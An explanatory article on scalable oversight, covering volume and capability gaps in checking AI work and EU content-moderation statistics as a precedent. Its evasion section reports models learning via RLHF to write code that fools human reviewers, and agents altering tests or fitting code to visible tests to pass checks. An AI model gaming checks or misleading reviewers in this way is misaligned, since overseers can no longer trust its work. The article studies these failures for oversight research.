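# The limits of scalable oversight: why human supervision falls behind AI output, and whether a weaker overseer can check a stronger system

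## What is scalable oversight, and how can supervision fall behind?

Scalable oversight is the part of AI safety research that looks for ways to keep supervision reliable as AI systems produce more work and become more capable than their overseers. An overseer may be a person, a team or another AI system, and the AI system whose work it checks is the overseen system. Researchers have used the term "scalable oversight" since at least 2016 and have applied it to two different worries, that there will be too much work to check and that the work will be too difficult to check. Work may also be shaped to get past the check, which can make either problem worse.

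### Two definitions

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) lists scalable oversight among five practical research problems about AI accidents. Its running example is a robot that cleans an office. The designers care about something like how happy the user would be after inspecting the result for a few hours. Nobody can spend that long on every practice run, so the designers rely on signals that are quicker to check, such as whether the user looks pleased or whether any dirt is visible on the floor. Those signals match the real objective only roughly, and a robot that learns from them alone can go wrong in ways that a thorough inspection would catch.

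The 2016 problem is therefore how to make the best use of a "limited oversight budget". One of the paper's proposals builds on reinforcement learning, which trains a system by trial and error with a numerical reward for good results. In the "semi-supervised" version, the system sees its reward on only a small fraction of its attempts. It has to learn from the rest by working out which easily observed signals predict the reward, and when they stop predicting it. As a first experiment, Amodei and colleagues suggested showing the reward on a random 10% of attempts and testing whether the system still learned nearly as fast. The problem arises even when the robot is no cleverer than its user, who could judge every run given enough time.

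The later definition is based on human skill rather than hours. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) defined the problem as how to supervise AI systems that may be better than people at most of the skills a task requires. They wanted supervision that still works when a model has knowledge people lack or is deliberately trying to mislead them. They cited the 2016 paper for the idea, and much of the literature has since treated the two definitions as one. For instance, Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Wardens*, describe people struggling with both the volume of output and the complexity of tasks, without separating the two. The survey *AI Alignment* (2023) does distinguish between the cost of frequent human evaluation and the difficulty of evaluating complex behaviour.

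The 2022 experiment by Bowman and colleagues involved both problems, missing knowledge and missing time. People answered multiple-choice questions with and without an AI chat assistant that was often wrong. Some questions came from MMLU, a set of exam questions that often need specialist knowledge. Others were about a story of roughly 5,000 words, which takes 15 to 30 minutes to read, and participants had only five minutes. On their own, they answered 57% of the exam questions and 49% of the story questions correctly. With the assistant they reached 75% and 77%, well above the model's best scores alone (66% and 67%). So the same assistant made up for missing knowledge in one task and missing time in the other. The study was small, with results from four people per task after the researchers excluded the strongest participant in each group. Nobody had trained the assistant to deceive people,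 and participants still sometimes accepted false claims that sounded confident.

### Supervision in training and in use

People supervise AI systems at two points, and a failure does different damage at each.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common training method, people rate a sample of the system's outputs. Developers then train a second model, the reward model, to imitate those ratings, and adjust the system until its outputs score well. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) separate three things that are easy to confuse here: whether an output is correct, whether a hurried human rater approves it, and whether the reward model predicts approval. Training directly targets only predicted approval. If raters regularly approve long, assertive answers, training rewards the system for producing them, whether or not they are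 correct.

When a system is in use, the overseer approves or stops particular actions, which is what people usually mean by a human in the loop. Amodei and colleagues considered a robot that asks a person before doing anything risky. They noted that the robot may need to take too many actions for anyone to check, or take them too fast for anyone to judge. The robot could ask only about the dangerous actions, but then the scheme depends on the robot's own judgement of danger.

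A wrong approval in use lets one bad action through. A habitual error in training can affect everything the system does afterwards.

### One reviewer, three kinds of trouble

Suppose a software engineer must approve every change that AI agents propose to a company's payment system. An AI agent is an AI system that carries out tasks by itself, and these agents can edit code and run programs. The engineer reads each proposed change, called a pull request, perhaps runs it, and either merges it or sends it back.

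Say the reviewer can read twenty changes a day carefully, and the agents propose two hundred. The reviewer could understand any of these changes, but has time only to read a tenth of them properly or skim them all. Either way, a bug they would have recognised gets through because nobody looked at it for long enough. This is the volume gap, the difference between how much an AI system produces and how much its overseers can examine. In *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, a talk about OpenAI's automated code reviewer, Trębacz defined scalable oversight as making people's ability to verify code grow as quickly as AI's ability to produce it.

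Buck Shlegeris, in *Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem* (2024), argues that this is the more central use of oversight techniques. A project has to oversee many actions, so it must decide how much human labour to spend on each one, and that amount limits how subtle a problem the overseers can catch. Shlegeris also distinguishes throughput from latency. A reviewer may get through enough changes in a week but still respond to each one too late, leaving the agents idle.

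Now suppose the agents propose a single change and the reviewer has a whole week to check it. The change replaces the routine that encrypts card numbers with a faster one, and its safety depends on mathematics the reviewer never studied. They can read every line, run every test and still not know whether to approve it. The problem is the capability gap, the difference in skill between the overseen system and its overseer. The gap depends on who is reviewing, and a cryptographer might be able to decide in an afternoon. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) describes supervision as failing when an agent works outside the reviewer's expertise, which takes much less skill than outperforming every human expert.

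At the extreme, there is no clear line between the two gaps. Shlegeris points out that some actions could be so subtle that checking one would cost more than the entire project, and then "too expensive to check" and "impossible to check" amount to the same thing. But he expects much of the danger to come from early systems that are not far ahead of people. An all-out investigation would expose almost any single bad action by such a system. Bad actions get through because nobody can pay to investigate every action that thoroughly.

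Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) argue in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* that the volume of AI output threatens to overwhelm human oversight long before the output exceeds expert understanding. They know of no literature on scaling human oversight to large volumes of AI work. Their claim about timing is plausible for code, but the person overseeing the work is often not the relevant expert, and the output exceeds that person's understanding much earlier.

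The remaining problem is evasion, which is behaviour by the overseen system that makes bad work harder for the overseer to detect, whether the system intends it or merely picked it up in training. Evasion can arise even when the reviewer has only a handful of changes to check and is competent to judge them all. Suppose the agents were rewarded in training for getting code approved by reviewers much like this one. They may then write code that passes review but isn't good.

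Wen and colleagues produced the unintended kind in an experiment. They first found that people checking programs wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests for each one. To approximate this habit, they trained a model with a reward for passing the two simplest tests available for each problem. Ten students of computing or electronics then judged programs written before and after the training. They had ten minutes per program and could write and run their own tests. They approved 14.3 percentage points more of the programs written after training, though the share of correct programs barely changed, and their error rate rose from 31.3% to 45.7%. The new programs were harder to read and contained fewer of the common mistakes that people look for, and some faulty ones passed every test the reviewers wrote. The model was tiny by 2026 standards, so the percentages should not be applied to current models.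 But the cause, a reward that copied the reviewers' own shortcuts, does not obviously depend on model size.

An agent can pass a check it should have failed without trying to evade it. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) describes an agent that wrote the seven tests a task asked for but put them in a new file, although the grading rules required an existing one. The agent still got credit because the check was too weak, and nothing suggested that it had exploited the weakness. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) collects cases in which an agent takes a shortcut, such as looking up the original human-written fix, altering the tests, or fitting its code to the tests it can see. The finished code may look legitimate in all of these cases, so an overseer needs a record of what the agent did to tell them apart. The difference matters because a designer can often fix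 a weak check by tightening it, but shortcuts depend on how the agent approaches the task, and *The Verification Horizon* concludes that hardening the test environment cannot fully remove them.

### Terms for measuring a check

A few terms recur wherever researchers measure how well a check works, whether a person or a machine does the checking.

A classifier is a model that assigns items to categories. One example is an automated reviewer that sorts code changes into faulty and sound.

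Precision is the share of flagged items that are actually bad. When it is low, the engineer spends the day investigating false alarms. Recall is the share of bad items that the check flags. When recall is low, faulty changes reach the payment system without warning.

The base rate is the share of items that are bad before anyone checks them. If bad items are very rare, even a good classifier can produce mostly false alarms.

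Elo ratings come from chess, where the difference between two players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other. Oversight researchers use them by treating a check as a contest between the overseer and the overseen system, which the system wins if bad work gets through.

Precision and recall usually trade off against each other, and the best balance differs between training and use. In *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) describe OpenAI's code reviewer and explain that engineers bypass a noisy tool. The company therefore gave up some recall for precision. It wanted the reviewer to comment only when the expected benefit of catching a real bug outweighed the time needed to verify the comment and the expected harm of a false alarm. The automated checks that shape a model during training should instead catch as many mistakes as possible,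 even if they raise more false alarms. Trębacz and colleagues warn against using one checker for both jobs, because a model that over-optimises for the training check may pick up habits, such as overcautious or stylised output, that make later review worse.

### Remedies that do not carry over

A remedy for one of these problems may not help with another. Ten more engineers would clear the queue of two hundred changes, but they couldn't check the encryption routine if none of them knew the mathematics. A cryptographer could help check it, but the review would be slow and expensive and wouldn't shorten the queue. Debate, in which two AI systems argue opposite sides before a weaker judge, is also meant to address the capability gap, but it too takes up the judge's time. Adding engineers also won't help if all eleven write the same simple tests, because code from a system trained to pass such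 tests will get past all of them.

Automated review is the obvious way to handle volume. By October 2025, OpenAI's reviewer was handling more than 100,000 outside pull requests a day. It is harder to establish whether the reviewer would catch code written to evade it, partly because the same underlying model, given different tasks, both writes and reviews the code. Trębacz and colleagues monitor for problems by measuring how often the reviewer's comments lead to a change in the code. Comments did so 46% of the time for code written entirely by OpenAI's coding agent and 53% of the time for code written by people. They read this as a sign that oversight is not weakening in any meaningful way, though they admit that no clean direct measurement exists. The comparison is weak evidence about evasion, since a fault the reviewer misses produces no comment and so does not enter either percentage.

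A method built to catch bad work from an untrustworthy model may catch only one kind. Wen and colleagues tested a probe, a detector that works from a model's internal activity. The technique had been almost perfect at detecting flawed programs from a model that researchers had deliberately trained to write them when a trigger appeared. The same technique did no better than chance on the model that had accidentally learned to win approval.

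## Why can people not review everything posted online?

Social networks and online shops had more content than people could review long before there were AI agents to supervise, and European law requires them to publish figures on how they handle it. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, a service that removes or restricts something a user posted must tell that user why. The European Commission's *How the Digital Services Act enhances transparency online* calls each explanation a "statement of reasons". Online platforms send a copy, without personal details, to a public database, where each entry represents one moderation decision.

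### More posts than anyone could read

In early September 2026, the European Commission's *DSA Transparency Database* listed 3,804,771,378 content moderation decisions from the previous 180 days, or about 21 million a day. A reviewer who spends 30 seconds on each item without a break can check 960 in an eight-hour shift. Checking one day's decisions would take about 22,000 such shifts.

Much of this is not what people usually mean by content moderation. Maynard's *From Aggregate Reports to Individual Decisions* found that Google Shopping accounts for the large majority of entries, nearly all of them product listings that fell outside the marketplace's scope. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) gives a better count for social media. It covers every decision that eight large platforms, including Facebook, TikTok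 and YouTube, sent to the database in the second half of 2025. There were 630 million, or about 3.4 million a day. Reviewing one day's decisions would take roughly 3,600 shifts.

The platforms do have that many moderators. Meta's *Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025) lists about 7,900 people who review Facebook and Instagram posts in the EU's official languages, and another 4,600 worldwide who handle material such as nudity, where language rarely matters. TikTok had 3,738 moderators for the EU in the first half of 2026, according to Social Media Today (2026). YouTube reported 6,024, though Trujillo and colleagues note that it gave no context for the number. Together, the three companies report more than 20,000 moderators, although they do not all count the same thing and some of these people also review posts from outside Europe.

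So people could, in theory, take a quick look at every post that the big social platforms restrict. But they would have to find those posts first, and the database leaves out everything that a platform screened and left up. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) puts the number of items posted on Facebook and Instagram in that quarter at "hundreds of billions", of which the company removed less than 1%. Even 200 billion would mean about 2.2 billion items a day. Reviewing each item for 30 seconds would take 2.3 million shifts a day, and even one second per item would take about 75,000. Meta's entire safety and security team has around 40,000 people.

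TikTok's numbers are smaller but lead to the same conclusion. Business Cafe's *TikTok releases Q4 2025 Community Guidelines Enforcement Report* reports that TikTok removed 175.3 million videos worldwide in three months, about 0.5% of uploads. That implies about 35 billion uploads, or 380 million a day. Watching 30 seconds of each would take about 400,000 eight-hour shifts a day.

Thirty seconds is a rough assumption. A reviewer can dismiss obvious spam in two seconds, while a long video or a defamation claim takes far longer. But no plausible average would close a gap this large, and reviewers can't easily cover for each other because they work in different languages. Meta listed three reviewers each for Estonian and Latvian, one for Maltese and none for Irish. A sudden flood of Estonian posts would overwhelm the three Estonian reviewers, even if many Spanish reviewers had time to spare.

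Platforms marked 43% of the decisions in the Commission's database as fully automated. The true share is probably higher, because platforms interpret the label differently. Trujillo and colleagues found that Facebook and Instagram had marked none of their decisions as fully automated, even though Meta's reports describe extensive automation. X marked nearly all of its decisions as involving no automation, despite making them almost instantly. Meta reported that automated systems made 81% of Facebook's 23.8 million removals of ordinary posts in the EU in the first half of 2025.

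### How software decides what people see

People can review only a tiny fraction of posts, so platforms use software to choose which posts people see and to handle much of the rest. Meta describes a series of filters, the first of which do not analyze the post's content. These include rate limits, which stop many automated accounts by capping how quickly an account can act.

The next step is matching, in which the software compares a new post with a list of text, links, images, audio and video that Meta has already found to break its rules, and usually removes exact or nearly exact copies. This saves a lot of labour because one human decision can remove a million copies, but it also means that a wrong entry in the list can remove innocent posts on the same scale. Meta watches for unusual patterns in removals and successful appeals, and rechecks the suspect entry when it finds one.

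Matching cannot catch anything new, so platforms also use classifiers, which score each post on how likely it is to break a particular rule. Depending on the result, Meta's systems may leave the post up, show it to fewer people, remove it or send it to a human reviewer.

A simple version of this step has two thresholds. The software removes anything that scores above the higher one and leaves up anything below the lower one. People review what falls between. If *N* is the number of posts a day and *S(t)* is the share that score at least *t*, then:

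human queue = *N* × (*S*(review threshold) − *S*(removal threshold))

Take an invented platform with 10 million posts a day. Suppose 40,000 of them score 0.95 or more, 60,000 score between 0.80 and 0.95, and 300,000 score between 0.50 and 0.80. The same posts and the same classifier can then produce very different amounts of human work, again at 30 seconds an item:

| Software removes from | People review from | Human queue per day | Eight-hour shifts |
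|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.80 | 60,000 | 63 |
| 0.95 | 0.50 | 360,000 | 375 |
| 0.80 | 0.50 | 300,000 | 313 |
| 0.80 | 0.80 | 0 | 0 |

If the platform has 100 reviewers on duty, they can handle 96,000 items a day, so it cannot send them everything above 0.50. It can either leave the doubtful posts up or let the software remove more of them, both without review. The thresholds therefore depend partly on the number of reviewers. Shlegeris's point about limited labour in AI oversight applies here too.

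Meta ranks posts for review by severity, how fast they are spreading and how likely they are to break a rule. It does not publish a formula, but a simple calculation shows why likelihood alone would be a poor guide. A post with a 30% chance of breaking a rule and a million expected viewers accounts for 300,000 expected views of bad content, while one with a 90% chance and a hundred viewers accounts for 90. A reviewer with time for only one should take the first, even though it is probably fine. Reviewers work down the ranking until they run out of time, so the threshold for review depends on how much time they have.

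The share of removals that software makes alone varies widely between rules. In the EU figures for Facebook, it was 99% for spam, 94% for adult nudity and sexual activity, 49% for hateful conduct, 15% for bullying and harassment, and 11% for violence and incitement. A threat and a joke between friends may use the same words, so it makes sense that people decide more of these cases. Some of the difference may also come from how posts reach Meta, since a victim of bullying is more likely to report a post than someone who scrolls past spam.

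User reports can also send posts to human reviewers, including posts that the classifier scored too low. Meta says a person reviews anything a user reports as illegal under the Digital Services Act, though repeat reports of the same item receive the first decision. Users sent about 654,000 of these notices about Facebook in six months, or about 3,600 a day, which people can handle. But someone has to recognise the problem and report it, which is less likely in a closed group whose members all approve of the post.

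Finally, the owner of a removed post can appeal for another review, and so can a person whose report Meta rejected. People on Facebook contested about 2.25 million removals of ordinary posts in the same six months, so automated removal creates new review work as well as saving it.

Meta also trains its classifiers on reviewers' decisions. Before launching a new classifier, it runs the software without acting on the results while people check what it would have done. After launch, staff audit random samples of decisions by both the software and the reviewers. Some of the human work has therefore shifted from reviewing posts to checking the software that classifies them. This takes far fewer people, but an error that does not show up in the samples or appeals can repeat across millions of posts.

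### From volunteers to contractors to machines

Early bulletin boards and forums were small enough for volunteers to read most of what people posted. Reddit and Wikipedia still depend heavily on volunteers, but the big commercial platforms built paid workforces, largely through outside companies. Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) notes that Meta has used reviewers from firms such as the consultancy Accenture. Meanwhile, platforms used software to look for spam and abuse at scale.

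This work harmed some moderators. Contract moderators could spend whole shifts looking at killings, child abuse and self-harm. In 2020 Facebook agreed to pay $52 million to settle a lawsuit in which American moderators said the job had given them post-traumatic stress disorder and other conditions. *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Dupré, 2026) also mentions the poor treatment and low pay of moderators at Sama, Meta's longtime contractor in Africa. Meta says its contracts now require psychological support, including counselling sessions and a 24-hour service.

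The harm that distressing material does to reviewers makes human review harder to scale. Better classifiers send reviewers fewer easy cases, but the remaining cases may be more distressing, and ranking severe material first concentrates it further. Hiring more reviewers would shorten the queue but expose more people to this material.

TikTok has shifted much of its moderation from people to automated systems. *TikTok rolls out more European content oversight* (Kroet, 2024) reports that the company had 6,287 moderators for the EU in late 2023 and 6,354 in the first half of 2024. Two years later it had 3,738, a fall of 41%, although it had added 64 since the previous count. Social Media Today reports that TikTok removed around 104 million uploads in the first half of 2026, 94.1% of them without human review. People were involved in the other 6 million or so removals, about nine per moderator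 per day. The moderators presumably spend most of their time on other things, such as appeals and posts they decide to leave up.

### Meta's 2026 plan

Until recently, automation mostly handled the clear cases and left the doubtful ones to people. Meta now wants AI systems built on large language models to handle many of the doubtful ones too. In December 2025, it wrote in its integrity report that these models would mean "less human review" in areas that were easy to automate.

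Meta announced the full plan in March 2026 in *Boosting Your Support and Safety on Meta's Apps With AI*. Meta (2026) said it would introduce the systems across its apps "over the next few years" and rely less on outside vendors. People would still write the rules, train and test the systems, and make the highest-risk decisions, such as those on appeals against disabled accounts and reports to the police. Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) added that the company would switch to what it calls "AI-first enforcement" only after a system had consistently beaten the existing methods in all its tests, including comparisons with its most experienced reviewers.

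Some of the promised gains are in volume. Meta had been reviewing posts in around 80 languages, and said the new systems cover languages spoken by 98% of people online and can add capacity in any of them as needed. That would help with the Estonian problem, if the systems work as well in less common languages as in widely spoken ones. Other gains are in detection. In early tests, one system found 5,000 scam attempts a day that no review team had caught. Another detected an account takeover based on a new location, a changed password and profile edits, each of which would have looked harmless to a reviewer.

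Meta thinks software is better suited than people to repetitive review of graphic content and to policing drug sellers and scammers, who keep changing their tactics. Automating the review of graphic content would spare people some of the harm described above. Software can also respond to a new scam tactic faster than a contractor can retrain thousands of reviewers, but early tests cannot show how well it will work after scammers have had months to learn what gets past it.

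The change came much faster than "the next few years" suggests. In June 2026 the Financial Times reported, according to a Chinese summary, 凤凰网科技's *Meta被曝使用AI取代人工审核员 大模型已接管50%请求* (2026), that language models had already taken over about half of Meta's requests for human review that year. The newspaper's sources expected the switch to save billions of dollars a year. Human review of some types of content could fall by more than 90%, and The News International's *Why Meta plans to replace 90% of content moderation with AI* (2026) gives the end of the year as the target. The headline of Hutchinson (2026), *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI*, describes a cut in staff rather than in the amount of human review.

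The language model takes over the review of many of the posts that score between the two thresholds. The thresholds then depend less on staffing, since a platform can lower the review threshold by paying for more computing instead of hiring more people. A doubtful post may also be scored, reviewed and removed automatically, and a person may see it only if somebody appeals.

By November, Meta employees had told the Guardian that the company had cut staff too deeply. *Meta Insiders Concerned Over A.I. Content Moderation Push* (Heer, 2026) quotes the newspaper's description of "skeleton teams", some of which had lost half or two-thirds of their people. Dupré adds that employees found the AI poor at nuance, especially outside English, and that users found it harder to get mistakes fixed. Meta replied that in its latest tests the systems made fewer mistakes than people, on average, and found more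 violations. That average could hide worse results in smaller languages, where the employees reported much of the trouble.

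## How well do classifiers police content, and does the precedent apply to AI systems?

A classifier can be right about 99.9% of all posts and still be wrong about half of the posts it flags, because bad posts are rare. The same arithmetic applies to any search for a few bad items among many good ones, including a search through the work of AI agents.

### Why rare violations mean many false alarms

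Suppose users upload a billion posts, and 0.1% of them, or one million, break the rules. A classifier with 95% recall catches 950,000 of these and misses 50,000. If its false positive rate is 0.1%, it also wrongly flags 999,000 of the 999 million posts that follow the rules. Only 950,000 of the 1,949,000 posts it flags break the rules, so its precision is about 49%.

If *b* is the base rate, *r* is recall and *f* is the false positive rate, then:

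precision = *br* / (*br* + (1 − *b*)*f*)

The same classifier looks excellent or terrible depending on the base rate:

| Share of the billion posts that are bad | Bad posts caught | Good posts flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 95,000,000 | 900,000 | 99% |
| 1% | 9,500,000 | 990,000 | 91% |
| 0.1% | 950,000 | 999,000 | 49% |
| 0.01% | 95,000 | 999,900 | 9% |

So a platform can get high precision from an ordinary classifier by running it where bad posts are common, for instance on posts that users have reported. To reach 95% precision on the full billion posts with the same recall, the classifier could wrongly flag at most one good post in 20,000. Raising the removal threshold reduces wrong flags, but it also lets more bad posts through.

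A base rate of 0.1% is realistic. Meta has reviewers label samples to estimate "prevalence", the share of views that go to content that breaks a particular rule. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) put it at 0.15% to 0.16% for violent and graphic content on Facebook in late 2025, and at 0.09% to 0.11% for nudity and sexual activity on Instagram. The Instagram figure had been 0.06% to 0.07% in the previous period, but Meta attributed the apparent rise to changes in how it trained reviewers and organised their work, so the estimated base rate depends partly on the reviewers.

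With base rates this low, accuracy (the share of all decisions that are right) is almost uninformative. The classifier in the example has an accuracy of 99.895%, slightly less than the 99.9% that a classifier would score if it never flagged anything.

Recall matters more than precision but is much harder to measure. Staff can check precision by reviewing a thousand flagged posts and counting the mistakes. Checking recall means finding the bad posts that the classifier missed, which in the example make up about one in 20,000 of the posts left up. A random sample of 10,000 would more likely than not contain none. Finding a hundred would take about two million reviews, or roughly 2,100 eight-hour shifts at 30 seconds per review. Staff can save time by sampling more heavily from posts with middling scores, but that won't turn up the bad posts that the classifier scored as clearly harmless.

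### The error rates that platforms report

TikTok removed about 112 million pieces of content in the EU in the second half of 2025. Its systems handled 93.8% of the violating content without human review, and the company said 97.6% of automated decisions were "confirmed as correct", according to Social Media Today. That works out at about 105 million automated removals and 2.5 million mistakes, or nearly 14,000 a day.

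Some of those mistakes are much more serious than others. Mobile Marketing Reads' *TikTok EU users reach 178 million* reports that the total covers videos, livestreams, advertisements, product listings and, for the first time, comments. Losing a comment is usually less serious than losing a product listing that someone depends on for their living.

The meaning of "confirmed" also matters. TikTok's *DSA Transparency Report September 2023* (2023) treats the outcome of user appeals as the relevant measure of the company's automated systems, so a wrong removal that nobody appeals counts as a success. The 97.6% figure is much more meaningful if staff instead recheck a random sample.

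The EU has since required platforms to report accuracy, precision and recall separately. Trujillo and colleagues collected the overall figures that platforms filed for the second half of 2025, including these:

| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 100% | 96% | 52% |
| Instagram | 100% | 97% | 73% |
| TikTok | 91.8% | 97.6% | 93.8% |
| Snapchat | 84% | 94% | 95% |
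| YouTube (user content) | 98.9% | 86.4% | 0.15% |
| YouTube (ads) | 97.7% | 96.3% | 99.96% |

TikTok's recall is the same number as the share of violating content that its software handled alone, which is probably not a coincidence. If TikTok found 1,000 violations, software would have removed 938 of them and people the other 62. At 97.6% precision, the software would also have removed about 23 innocent items. It would then have been right about 938 of these 1,023 items, or 91.7%, which is almost exactly the accuracy that TikTok reported. The calculation seems to leave out the innocent posts that the software correctly left alone, since including them would push accuracy well above 99%. If this reading is right, TikTok's "recall" is the share of known violations that software handled, and violating videos that nobody found do not lower it.

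Facebook's figures look worse because software misses almost half of all violations, but Facebook may be counting violations that TikTok leaves out. YouTube's 0.15% is hard to take literally, because the company also reported about 30 million actions against user content on its own initiative. Snapchat's three numbers can't all describe the same set of posts, since its precision and recall together imply an accuracy of at least 88%. The table is therefore no use for ranking platforms. The precision figures are more believable than the recall figures, if only because precision is much easier to check.

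TikTok's precision is also open to some doubt. Business Cafe reports that TikTok removed 175.3 million videos worldwide in the last quarter of 2025 and reinstated 8.4 million after further review. Reinstatements therefore equalled 4.8% of removals, twice the error rate implied by the EU figure. The two rates cover different places and types of content, and some of the reinstated videos may have been removed in an earlier quarter. But reinstatements include only the mistakes that somebody noticed, so the true error rate could be higher.

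In January 2025, Meta's policy chief, Joel Kaplan, wrote in *More Speech and Fewer Mistakes* that one or two of every ten removals the previous month may have been wrong. Meta was removing millions of items a day, so that would mean hundreds of thousands of mistakes a day. Kaplan announced that Meta would stop automatically searching for less serious violations and wait for users to report them, which lowers recall in exchange for higher precision.

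By the end of the year, Meta was reporting that less than 0.1% of all content on Facebook and Instagram had been removed incorrectly. This is about a hundredth of the earlier figure, but the two aren't comparable, because the earlier one is a share of removals rather than of all posts. Meta removes less than 1% of posts. If it removed exactly 1%, and wrongly removed 0.1%, one removal in ten would be a mistake. Both numbers are upper limits, so the true error rate among removals could be much lower, and the 96% precision that Facebook reported in the EU suggests that it is. Still, 0.1% of 200 billion posts would be 200 million wrong removals in three months.

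Meta claims that its 2026 language-model systems beat human reviewers on average. The claim doesn't include an error rate, and the result depends on who decides the right answer in the test. Meta has also begun using AI to help measure the prevalence of violating content. If similar models both moderate posts and label the samples used for that measurement, violations that both miss would make the published prevalence too low.

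Another common statistic is the share of removals that a platform makes before anyone complains. Meta removed more than 159 million scam advertisements in 2025, 92% of them before a user reported them. That percentage excludes advertisements that stayed up, so it can be accurate even if Meta failed to protect Facebook and Instagram users from scam advertisements. The European Commission accused Meta of that failure in December 2026, as PYMNTS's *EU Wants Meta to Beef Up Anti-Scam Protections* (2026) reports.

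### What appeals can tell us

According to the European Commission, users in the EU have appealed 165 million moderation decisions through the platforms' own procedures since the Digital Services Act took effect, and platforms have reversed 30% of them. That rate covers only appealed decisions, so it doesn't show how often moderation decisions overall are wrong.

We can't infer a platform's error rate from its reversal rate on appeal alone, because people who think they have done nothing wrong are more likely to appeal. Suppose a platform removes 10,000 posts, 500 of them by mistake, and 40% of the people whose posts were wrongly removed appeal, along with 5% of everyone else. That makes 200 justified appeals and 475 unjustified ones. If the platform decides them all correctly, it reverses about 30%, although its error rate was 5%. The other 300 mistakes stand because nobody contested them.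 With different appeal rates, a much higher or lower error rate could produce the same 30%.

Users can also go to an independent dispute body, such as Appeals Centre Europe in Dublin. The Stanford Center for Internet and Society notes that it started with a grant from the trust that runs Meta's Oversight Board. The centre handles complaints about posts that platforms left up as well as posts they removed, so it offers some evidence about missed violations, which the platforms' own figures mostly lack.

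Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report April 2025 to March 2026* covers more than 10,200 decisions. In 72% of them, the centre found for the user by default because the platform did not hand over the content, so these decisions don't measure how well platforms moderate. In the roughly 2,900 cases where the centre's staff could see the content, they disagreed with the platform 59% of the time. The rate was 52% for content that platforms had removed and 63% for content they had left up.

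The overall rate rose to 74% in the year to September 2026, according to Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report Reveals Extent of Scams on Social Media* (2026). EconoTimes' *EU Appeals Center Finds Rule Breaches in 86% of 1,000+ Scam Cases* (2026) reports that this rate covers nearly 5,000 decisions, and that the centre found violations in 86% of more than 1,000 cases about suspected scams that platforms had left up. Without the scam cases, the rate would still be about 71%, so they explain only a small part of the rise.

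Rates at other bodies differ. DSA Observatory's *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement* gives 84.4% for a body called User Rights, and eucrim's *Two Years of the Digital Services Act* gives 52% of resolved disputes among the cases dispute bodies reviewed in the first half of 2025.

These samples are even more selective than ordinary appeals. A user has to know that the body exists and care enough to fill in the forms. Three campaign groups supplied more than 1,000 of the cases that Appeals Centre Europe reviewed. Platforms also influence the sample by choosing what to share. Google handed over only two of the more than 850 items that the centre requested in the latest period.

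A reversal may also reflect a disagreement about what the rule means. Appeals Centre Europe's decisions do not bind platforms. It made about 1,000 decisions for the campaign groups and knows of only a handful that platforms carried out. Platforms rejected or ignored the rest.

Even so, some of the findings are hard to dismiss. The centre reviewed 291 posts that TikTok had left up after someone reported them as hate speech, and judged that 242 broke TikTok's own rules. Users had already pointed these posts out, so the failure went beyond a classifier missing them among many others.

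### Context, smaller languages and coded wording

The same words can be harmless in one place and abusive in another, so a classifier has to take account of whom a comment is about. After a Champions League match between Liverpool and Galatasaray in March 2026, people on Instagram compared Black players to monkeys, using words that would be fine under a video from a zoo. Appeals Centre Europe had reviewed 20 of these cases by the time of its report, and found that Meta should have removed the comment in every one. Platforms also remove content that they should leave up. Facebook took down a Czech photographer's artistic nude even though the photographer had blurred the nipples, as Meta's rules require. Appeals Centre Europe's latest cases include satire that automated systems removed.

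Classifiers also tend to do worse in languages with little text online, because there is less for them to learn from. *Trading nuance for scale?* (Papaevangelou and Votta, 2025) analysed 439 million moderation decisions from an EU database, made in late 2023 and early 2024. Platforms applied 99% of them uniformly across Europe, and automated decisions were faster and more uniform than manual ones. The database does not record a post's language, so it can't show whether uniform treatment meant worse treatment for speakers of smaller languages.

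The best evidence of a language problem comes from campaigners. The Slovak group digiQ brought Appeals Centre Europe cases about hate speech, nearly all of it in Slovak, that automated filters had missed or platforms had never assessed. The centre sided with digiQ in 84% of the cases it could review, compared with 64% for a Polish group. Both groups chose which posts to submit, so these figures do not measure how often platforms miss hate speech in either language, but they do show that clear violations in Slovak stayed up.

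Such a failure would barely change an overall average. If a language accounts for 0.1% of bad posts, a classifier could miss every one of them and its recall would fall only from 95% to 94.9%. Partly for this reason, EU rules require the largest platforms to break down their accuracy figures by language. Trujillo and colleagues found that TikTok, YouTube and Snapchat had reported by country instead. A figure for Belgium, for example, combines Dutch, French and German. They also found that X had covered only seven of the EU's 24 official languages and that Pinterest had provided no breakdown.

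Users can also change their wording to get past filters. "Unalive", for example, became a common substitute for "kill" on TikTok. Many of these users are not breaking any rule and just want to discuss suicide or war without losing their audience. Platforms can retrain their classifiers once reviewers recognise a new term, but users may then invent another. Recall measured on last year's posts will therefore tend to overstate how much a classifier catches in this year's.

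Posters can only make their code so obscure, because their readers have to understand it. A moderator who speaks the language and reads the replies can usually work out what the code means.

### How far the comparison with AI systems goes

The main argument for content moderation as a precedent is that automated checks cover material nobody would otherwise review. TikTok's software took down 152.6 million videos worldwide in a single quarter, Business Cafe reports. Without automated checks, most of those would have stayed up until somebody complained. Millions of wrong removals do real harm, but careful human review of everything was never a realistic alternative. It isn't realistic either for a company whose agents propose ten times more code than its engineers can read. A mediocre automated reviewer may still be much better than no review, provided that engineers don't mistake its approval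 for proof that the code is safe.

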